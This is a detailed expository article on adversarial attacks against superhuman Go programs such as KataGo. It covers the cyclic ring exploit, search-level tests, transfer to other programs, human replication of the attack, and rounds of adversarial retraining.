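Until the adversary played move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The expert thought that any human who normally played at KataGo's level would easily find a saving move, and that someone who had played for only a few months might find one too. KataGo played elsewhere, and move 189 closed the last escape.

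The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover from losing so many stones. It typically detects the danger only about one move before the capture, far too late to save the group.

The cyclic adversary is still weak at ordinary Go. Tony Wang, the novice who had beaten the pass adversary, also won both games against the cyclic adversary reported in January, by 68.5 and 43.5 points. *Human games* gives two games against a version trained for 545 million steps, which he won by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black. He had beaten the pass adversary by much larger margins, so the cyclic adversary seems to have learned more ordinary Go. As before, it wrongly predicted that Wang would play like KataGo without search.

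The adversary's play also looks unskilled in many of the games it lost to KataGo. The expert examined ten of these games, and in all ten the adversary had built a ring or come within one stone of one. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn with correct play, but it let KataGo escape. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. KataGo may have made those moves in response to the danger, but they were also natural ways to finish a game in which it was far ahead.

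### Why KataGo thinks the ring is safe

Wu suggested that KataGo's network makes this error because it counts the same liberties several times when a group forms a ring. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to combine information from different parts of the group, including where its liberties are. It does this by passing information between nearby points, layer after layer. In a group shaped like a line or a tree, information from one end reaches the other end and stops, but in a ring it can keep going round. On this hypothesis, the network does not detect when it has returned to a point it has already counted.

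For example, the network could evaluate a ring with five liberties as if it had ten or fifteen. A group with that many liberties is rarely in immediate danger, so KataGo would not defend it.

KataGo's program gives the network liberty counts as an input, which should make such a mistake less likely. But a correct count of current liberties does not show whether a group can later make two eyes or connect to safety. The network still has to infer that, and the ring may cause errors at this step. Wu offered the idea as a hypothesis, and the January experiments did not examine the network's internals to test it.

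Tests on different board sizes give better evidence that the ring itself causes the losses. KataGo's usual training settings include boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, and the adversary trained on all of them. Wang and colleagues later tested it on each size, with 600 visits per move for the adversary and 8,192 for KataGo. The adversary formed the ring only on boards of at least 12 by 12, and those were the only sizes on which it won. Small boards differ in other ways, but if the adversary had another way to beat KataGo, it should have won at least occasionally without a ring.

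### Why more search doesn't find the danger in time

The early pass loses the game within two moves, but the capture of the ring may be more than 20 moves away.

Suppose the adversary needs 12 more moves to fill all the ring's liberties, and KataGo plays elsewhere each time. The capture comes on the 23rd move from now, counting both players' moves. A search that considered two moves per turn would have to follow about 8.4 million lines to cover every continuation of that length. With three moves per turn, it would have to follow about 94 billion.

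KataGo searches less evenly than this, following a few promising lines much further than the rest, so it could find the capture sooner. But its value network rates the ring as safe in nearly all the positions along the way, so the search gets no signal that this line needs more attention. The policy network can also make the problem worse by giving a low probability to the moves that save the ring. KataGo has to find the danger while it can still escape, which in the game above meant before move 189.

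### Does the scoring rule still matter?

The complaint that people would have removed the adversary's dead stones before counting does not apply to KataGo's ring. The adversary fills the ring's last liberty during normal play, so the stones come off the board under the basic rule of capture, before the players could discuss which stones are dead.

We can check this with another invented position. A ring of 40 KataGo stones encloses nine points, four with dead adversary stones on them and five empty. If KataGo keeps the ring, it gets all 49 points under area scoring once the players remove the dead stones. If the adversary captures the ring, it gets all 49 instead, which changes the score difference by 98 points.

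Under territory scoring, KataGo would have had nine points of territory and four prisoners, for a total of 13. After the capture, the adversary instead has 40 prisoners and 45 points of territory, for a total of 85. The change is again 98 points, not counting any stones the adversary plays to complete the capture.

In this position, the adversary gains slightly less from the capture under the strict Tromp-Taylor count, the rule critics thought was responsible for its first wins, than under the human rules. Before the capture, the five empty points inside the ring touch both colours and count for nobody, so KataGo has 40 points there and the adversary has four for its stones. After the capture, the adversary has 49 and KataGo has none, a change of 85 points.

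The pass-blocking defence also makes the final count less open to dispute. Defended KataGo cannot pass while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory, so it must first deal with stray stones like those in the first attack. The two kinds of count could still differ slightly in unusual positions, but an early pass can no longer produce a difference of more than 200 points.

The early pass also cannot explain the wins against KataGo without the defence. Those games used 2,048 visits, and the team's revised tests had found that the pass trick stopped working at 32 visits or more. KataGo's search was therefore enough to prevent the early pass in those games.

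A LessWrong commenter who looked at the first of the new games wrote, correctly, that KataGo had made a very serious blunder and that this addressed the concern about winning on a technicality. Pelrine also later captured rings by hand on KGS under ordinary human conditions. A Go player might still find the adversary's opening strange, but could not say that KataGo had really won these games.

### The January results

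Without search, defended KataGo lost 99.8 per cent of its games to the cyclic adversary. At 2,048 visits, the adversary's win rate against defended KataGo ranged from 72 to 79.6 per cent across the tests in the January version.

KataGo is extremely strong at 2,048 visits. Its rating at 512 visits is 4,500 by the team's corrected estimates, and each doubling of search up to that level added an average of about 240 points. Two more doublings at that rate would bring KataGo to about 4,980 at 2,048 visits, more than 1,100 points above the best human player, who should then win about one game in 700. This estimate relies on the same chain of comparisons, but an error of several hundred points would still leave KataGo far above any human in ordinary games.

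The control test removed the pass-blocking defence. Over 500 games at 2,048 visits, the adversary beat ordinary KataGo 77.6 per cent of the time. This was within the range it had achieved against the defended version, so the defence had not created the weakness. The adversary's training also carried over to a version of KataGo it had never played.

The team then tried much larger searches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins | 95% confidence interval |
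|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,048, without the defence | 500 | 388 (77.6%) | 74% to 81% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 41 (82%) | 69% to 91% |
| 10,000,000 | 25 | 18 (72%) | 51% to 88% |

The intervals in the last column, calculated here from the numbers of games, are wide for the tests with the most visits. At ten million visits, the adversary's true win rate could be anywhere from just above 50 to nearly 90 per cent. The ten-point drop between one million and ten million visits could easily be due to chance.

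The small samples are understandable given how much computation each game takes. KataGo examines about as many positions in one game at ten million visits as in 4,900 games of the same length at 2,048. Even 25 games are enough to show that a search of this size does not make KataGo safe. If the adversary had only a 10 per cent chance of winning each game, the probability of it winning 18 or more of the 25 would be far below one in a billion.

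Search helped KataGo, reducing the adversary's win rate from nearly 100 per cent without search to about 75 per cent at 2,048 visits. But the January results show no clear further fall when search increased almost 5,000-fold, to ten million visits.

The adversary's mistakes may explain some of its losses. In four of the ten losses that the Go expert studied, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring. If the same share applied to the 500 control games, converting those chances would have raised the adversary's win rate from 77.6 to about 87 per cent. Ten games are too few for a reliable estimate, and KataGo used 1,600 visits in them instead of 2,048. They do show that the adversary can lose even when KataGo has failed to protect the ring.

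### Why the published win rates were higher

The paper appeared at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in July 2023 under the new title *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. In its abstract, Wang and colleagues report a win rate of over 97 per cent against KataGo "running at superhuman settings". CHAI's summary gives 94 wins in 100 games against a superhuman version of KataGo, which falls between that rate and the January results.

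The cyclic adversary also improved against defended KataGo without search. FAR AI reports that it won all 1,000 games, up from 99.8 per cent in January.

The higher win rates are most likely due to more training. The adversary's performance at 2,048 visits was still improving late in the January training run, and by the time of the later games against Tony Wang it had trained for 545 million steps. That is about 16 times as many as the pass adversary, but less than 5 per cent of the nearly 12 billion used to train KataGo. The published paper's figure of over 97 per cent comes from new games with an improved adversary, so it does not correct the 77.6 per cent from January.

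For the same reason, comparing the published win rate with the January result at ten million visits does not show that the extra search lowered the adversary's win rate by 25 points. Part of that gap could come from the additional training. A fair comparison would use the same version of the adversary against every level of search, with several hundred games at each.

The pass adversary had done worse against search when the team repeated its tests, but the cyclic adversary's results became stronger between the January version and publication. The cyclic adversary also won when KataGo used ten million visits, so the claim that it can beat KataGo with search would hold despite much larger errors than a claim that depended on whether KataGo used 8 visits or 64.

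### Did KataGo have enough search?

The search levels discussed in xutw21's thread ranged from the 1,500 visits used in KataGo's self-play, through the 10,000 to 100,000 that Gleave had offered as a test, to the high millions or tens of millions that Wu gave for competitions.

The January tests exceeded all of these search levels except the top of Wu's range. At 2,048 visits, KataGo searched more than it had in training. One million visits was ten times the highest figure Gleave had suggested, and ten million was about as much search as a program uses in serious competition.

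The LessWrong commenter who welcomed the new games thought KataGo was still using much less search than people normally would. That is fair for the games at 2,048 visits if normal use means a tournament on powerful hardware, but not for the games at ten million visits.

The complaint about testing a component in isolation does not apply to these games either, because the adversary beat KataGo's policy network, value network and search working together as the program's designers intended. The critics were right to demand this test, since the pass adversary had failed it. A much larger search might still protect KataGo, especially if it could find the capture before the ring was trapped, but nobody had found how much search that would take.

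Gleave had wondered whether search made KataGo robust or only made its mistakes harder for an adversary to find. Search corrects the early pass almost at once, but for the cyclic attack, the evidence better fits the idea that search only made the mistake harder to find. The adversary kept losing to KataGo at 2,048 visits until it had trained long enough, and then it began to win most of its games, although KataGo's network and the amount of search had stayed the same.

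## Objections that outlived the cyclic attack

The cyclic adversary's wins did not depend on the scoring rule or on KataGo using little search. Critics could still say that the adversary had exposed a flaw in only one program, that it had help ordinary opponents don't get, or that some retraining would fix the problem.

### The same adversary against other programs

The team tried the cyclic adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without training it further. According to *Transfer*, a page on the project's website, it won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move. It won 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. An earlier ELF network had beaten top professionals with that amount of search.

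These rates are low compared with the 97 per cent achieved against KataGo. One reader commenting on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post from February 2023, concluded that the attack didn't work on other programs and was "more one particular AI having issues, than a fact about Go itself".

One of the paper's authors replied that even 3.5 per cent was far too high for such a weak player. Someone who won 3.5 per cent of games against the top-rated human would have a rating of about 3245, within the world's top 250. ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero are stronger than any human, and the adversary loses to a novice, so ordinary skill should have won it almost no games. The author added that the adversary beat both programs by capturing a ring of stones. The reader withdrew the objection.

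In these games, the adversary's search also modelled its opponent as KataGo, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, it repeatedly failed to predict the replies from Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The author said that modelling the other programs properly would have taken a lot of extra programming and might not have helped.

The website shows two of the adversary's wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 points as Black and 367.5 as White. With a komi of 6.5, those margins mean the adversary owned all 361 points on the board. Leela Zero had no stones left, so the players could not have disagreed about which were dead.

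Wu tested the other programs more directly by setting up ring positions by hand and running Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another reproduction of AlphaZero, on them. He reported in the same LessWrong discussion that all three misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did. He thought the adversary's win rates against these programs were low mainly because it had never trained against them, though differences in style might also make it harder to build a ring against some programs than others.

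The author also cited a video that seemed to show two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, making the same mistake, but cautioned that misjudging a test position does not prove that anyone can steer a whole game into it. By the time the paper appeared at ICML, however, Wang and colleagues could report that people outside the team had used the attack against FineArt and Sai, as well as Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

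### Pelrine's wins by hand

Kellin Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's game records, then used it without a computer's help. Under normal human playing conditions on KGS, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone outside the team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

Pelrine even won after giving the KGS bot nine handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. Wang and colleagues say a human professional with that head start would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or computer.

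*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives a recipe for the attack:

1. Make a small group in the program's territory, with barely enough room to live.
2. Let the program surround it, and loosely surround the program's stones in turn. The outer stones don't need to be safe as long as they stop the ring from escaping.
3. Start filling the ring's liberties, even if the race to capture looks hopeless. The program will often play elsewhere.
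4. Once clearly ahead, either capture the ring or settle the remaining territory.

A player can also begin with stones that are already dead and start the outer encirclement later.

None of these steps specifies an exact move, so Pelrine could adapt the plan to whatever the program did. The adversary adapted poorly when its opponent didn't reply like KataGo. Pelrine's win against Leela Zero is therefore better evidence of a shared weakness than the adversary's 6.1 per cent. The plan still requires skill, though. The post's author estimated from Pelrine's rating record that he was about a 6 dan amateur, comparable to an international master in chess, and doubted that most readers could copy him.

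### A separate attack on AlphaZero

Other programs besides KataGo have also lost to opponents trained to beat them. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) developed a general method for estimating how badly a player can do against such an opponent. Their attacker predicts its opponent's moves in much the same way as the pass and cyclic adversaries do. They tested the method on Go, poker and several other games.

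The attacker played Go against two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the value network learned. One learned from the final result of each game, and the other from estimates made 25 steps later. The second was about 207 Elo points stronger and won about 77 per cent of their games. Yet with AlphaZero searching 800 positions per move, the attacker won roughly 40 per cent of its games against the stronger version and only 20 per cent against the weaker one.

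Neither result proves that AlphaZero had a serious weakness, because an evenly matched opponent would win half the games. The attacker did much better when it trained first against AlphaZero searching 1 position, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. Timbers and colleagues say this raised the win rate to around 90 per cent, though Wang and colleagues read the graph as showing 65 per cent at the largest search.

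The paper gives win rates for these Go games but does not describe how the attacker won, so the wins may not have involved rings. The results are still evidence against the idea that KataGo was unusually fragile, because a separate team found that another program trained in much the same way lost most of its games to an attacker.

### Did the adversary have unfair help?

The cyclic adversary could query a frozen KataGo and practise against it without limit, advantages that few opponents get. Its training also took a lot of computing, which Wang and colleagues put at 2,223 V100 days, about 109 times as much as the pass adversary's and 14 per cent of KataGo's. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later estimated KataGo's training at 21,681 days, which lowers the share to about 10 per cent.

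Most of this computing went into beating KataGo when it used search. The first 227 million training steps took 164 days and produced a version that could beat KataGo when it did not search, by a method that did not yet involve a ring. The other 318 million steps took much longer, about 2,059 days, probably because KataGo had to search during the later training games, eventually with up to 131,072 visits per move.

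Tseng and colleagues propose a measure that helps to judge these costs. Suppose a player π may use a fixed amount of computing, I, on each move. In symbols, its training-compute robustness at level p is:

R(π, p) = min C(a)

C(a) is the computing needed to train adversary a. The minimum covers every adversary, trained by any method, that wins at least a fraction 1 − p of its games against π and uses at most I per move.

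With p at 0.5, R can't exceed the compute used to train π, because a copy of π would win half its games against the original. An attacker who could read π's parameters could make that copy without any training, so R would be zero. Gray-box access prevents this. The compute used in any successful attack is an upper limit on R, since another attack may need less. The cyclic adversary won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using about a tenth of the compute used to train KataGo.

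The adversary searched less than KataGo during the games, using 600 visits per move against KataGo's 4,096, or ten million in the largest test. The adversary's results did not improve when it searched more.

Pelrine's games remove much of the complaint about access. He couldn't query the KGS bot's network or train against it, and he didn't need a computer to choose his moves. But he had learned the method from a program that had those advantages. One LessWrong commenter therefore thought the fair description was that people can carry out a strategy that a computer found at considerable expense.

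Another commenter compared this to using a computer to prepare for a chess game against Magnus Carlsen. If the computer found a flaw in one of Carlsen's favourite openings, the player who used it would still get credit for the win. The first commenter replied that the credit would be less clear if the computer had played millions of games against a perfect simulation of Carlsen. The second answered that no one could memorise every line, so the computer would have to supply general ideas that the player could apply in new positions. The second also doubted that Carlsen had any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit as the adversary exploits KataGo.

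Tseng and colleagues propose a test called human robustness, which is more useful for judging whether KataGo has a serious weakness than asking who deserves the credit. A program fails the test if an all-knowing observer could hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill who, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. The observer chooses when the person steps in because otherwise the person would have to predict the program's mistakes or play better than it all the time.

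KataGo fails this test. An amateur who took over its side in time could capture the adversary's group inside the ring, which has few liberties and cannot be saved. Tseng and colleagues say amateurs can defend against the attacks virtually every time. This comparison between KataGo and amateurs doesn't depend on how the adversary found the position or how much training it needed.

The objection that the attack assumes a frozen opponent is harder to dismiss, because developers can replace a network once they know about a flaw. Wu soon began training KataGo to handle rings. Still, programs often run with fixed networks, so the assumption is realistic for a single game or even for months of play.

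### Retraining KataGo on rings

From mid-December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. Online players later found other forms of the attack, and adding them raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent.

Wu expected even this small share to matter because large, vulnerable rings are rare in normal games. He estimated in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that they occur in less than 0.1 per cent of games. When one appears in a top professional game, it usually makes the Go news. Wu reported that after two months of retraining, KataGo's predictions for many ring positions had changed dramatically and were still improving, though some kinds of ring were harder for it to learn than others.

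The original adversary soon stopped working. FAR AI reports that KataGo's May 2023 network, even without search, beat the adversary in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games. When that network searched with 32 visits per move, it won all 50 games.

Wang and colleagues also looked for changes inside the network. They compared two positions in which a single stone determined whether a ring was complete or broken. The network processed the two similarly through layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels, which carry separate kinds of information about the board, responded very differently. Retraining had changed the network's response to the complete ring in much the same way that breaking the ring did. This suggests that KataGo had learned something about rings themselves, though changes in a few channels do not show how broadly that learning applies.

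The team then trained the adversary against the retrained networks for another 168 million steps, which took 1,155 V100 days. The adversary won 188 of 400 games, or 47 per cent, against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. The new version still captured a ring, but at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

This was some progress for KataGo, because the original adversary had won 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues also found that each gain in win rate took more computing against the retrained networks than against those without the retraining. They thought much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much computing to be practical.

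### Attacks on the later KataGo networks

Tseng and colleagues tested whether another year of retraining had helped. They attacked KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024. Both had more than twice as much training on ring positions as the May 2023 network.

Against the December network, they found an attack that did not use a ring. Wu and the team call it the gift attack, and it works as follows:

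1. KataGo plays an unnecessary stone that lets the adversary capture two stones at once.
2. The adversary takes them with a single stone.
3. KataGo needs to capture that stone in return, but doing so would recreate an earlier position, which the rules forbid.
4. One of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life, and KataGo suffers a disastrous loss.

The gift adversary was trained with about 6 per cent as much compute as KataGo and won 91 per cent of games when KataGo made 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December network is already superhuman at 64 visits, but the attack became much less effective when KataGo searched more.

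Critics could reasonably say that this attack, like the early pass, depends on a detail of the rules. But KataGo had trained with rules against repeating positions, and its network has an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. Tseng and colleagues add that giving away the two stones would not help KataGo even if it could recapture.

Cyclic attacks also still worked. Another cyclic adversary won 65 per cent of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that built a larger, elongated ring. The new adversary won 75 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536.

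This last adversary was trained starting from the one that beat the May 2023 network, and it needed about 293 more V100 days. The May 2023 attack had needed 1,155 V100 days beyond the original adversary, yet it won less often at the same number of visits. The comparison is rough because the training schedules differed, but it doesn't suggest that an extra year of retraining made new ring attacks require more compute.

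### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had used few ring positions because they wanted to preserve its ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues gave a copy of the 2022 network more intensive adversarial training. In each round, they trained the network to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved network. They repeated this nine times. When training KataGo, they used games against the frozen adversary for 18 per cent of its games and normal self-play for the rest.

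With at least 16 visits, each network usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. This suggests that the networks mostly did not forget how to avoid a trap in one part of the board when the adversary moved it elsewhere. Each network still lost a few per cent of those games, which is surprising against opponents that play so badly in general.

The final network still lost to new attacks. The adversary from the ninth round won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. It favoured a very small group inside the ring. People would hardly notice the difference from earlier versions of the attack and could defend just as easily, but the defences the network had learned did not transfer well.

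Tseng and colleagues also tested the network against attackers that had not taken part in the nine rounds. They trained an early version of the cyclic adversary, which had not yet learned to use rings, against the final network. It found its own ring attack and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Its training used less than 5 per cent as much compute as the network's total training. A second new attacker won 91 per cent at 512 visits but also failed against larger searches.

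The extra training made the network weaker in ordinary play. The original 2022 network won 66 per cent of games against the final network, with 4,096 visits each. The difference is about 115 Elo points, almost four times the loss from the rule that stopped the early pass.

Tseng and colleagues report that, over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the networks to resist them. Fixing a known attack took fairly little computing, so they suggest that faster ways to generate many different attacks might eventually make KataGo safe. Another idea is to let KataGo keep learning while an attacker trains against it, so that the attacker no longer has the advantage of a frozen opponent.

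### Would a different kind of network help?

Wu suspected that KataGo counts a ring's liberties more than once partly because its network is convolutional. Each layer of such a network passes information only between neighbouring points on the board.

The LessWrong post expressed doubt that this was the whole explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems involving groups with liberties on the inside. Wu answered that the ring itself made the difference. When he edited the positions to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement usually disappeared. He was more than 70 per cent confident that the main cause was this network design combined with the rarity of large rings. He did not know whether a transformer, whose layers can directly combine information from distant points, would do better.

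Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a design originally developed for images. It learned only from its own self-play games, so it could not have inherited KataGo's mistakes. They estimated that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary, with no training against the transformer, still won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

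This result is strong evidence against blaming convolutional networks alone, but it is less informative about how much compute an attack needs. The transformer had trained for only 563 V100 days, while its attacker had trained for 2,632 in total. About 409 of the attacker's days were spent specifically on the transformer, equal to nearly three-quarters of the transformer's own training. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would detect the danger. They also cite work on a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs, which was more resistant to a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

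The table lists the main attacks on networks that were trained against rings or had a different design. Training cost is the attacker's total training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of its opponent's.

| Network under attack | Visits | Attack | Training cost | Attacker's wins |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 6% | 91% |
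| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Large ring | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Large ring | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | New ring attack | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Ninth-round adversary | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ninth-round adversary | 26% | 42% |
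| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 467% | 78% |

More search helped in every case where the table gives the same attack at two search levels, but often not enough. Tseng and colleagues compared these improvements with how quickly a network's win rate rises when it searches more against a fixed version of itself. The defended networks improved more slowly than this against the strongest ring attacks. Search worked much better against the gift attack and the new attack on the nine-round network, so the old objection about weak search still partly applies to those two attacks.

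These results describe KataGo up to May 2024. They do not show how often the same attacks would beat networks released since then, or how much compute it would take to train new attacks.

### Why the early pass was easier to fix

The early pass needed no retraining, because a simple check before each pass was enough to stop the pass adversary.

A simple rule against making rings wouldn't work, because KataGo often has to surround enemy stones and many rings are safe. The program would have to recognise when a ring is in danger and find a move that saves it, perhaps by capturing the group inside, connecting to other stones or breaking through the surrounding ones. Training on examples taught KataGo to do this against the original adversary, but new adversaries won again by changing the ring's size, its place on the board or the stones inside it.
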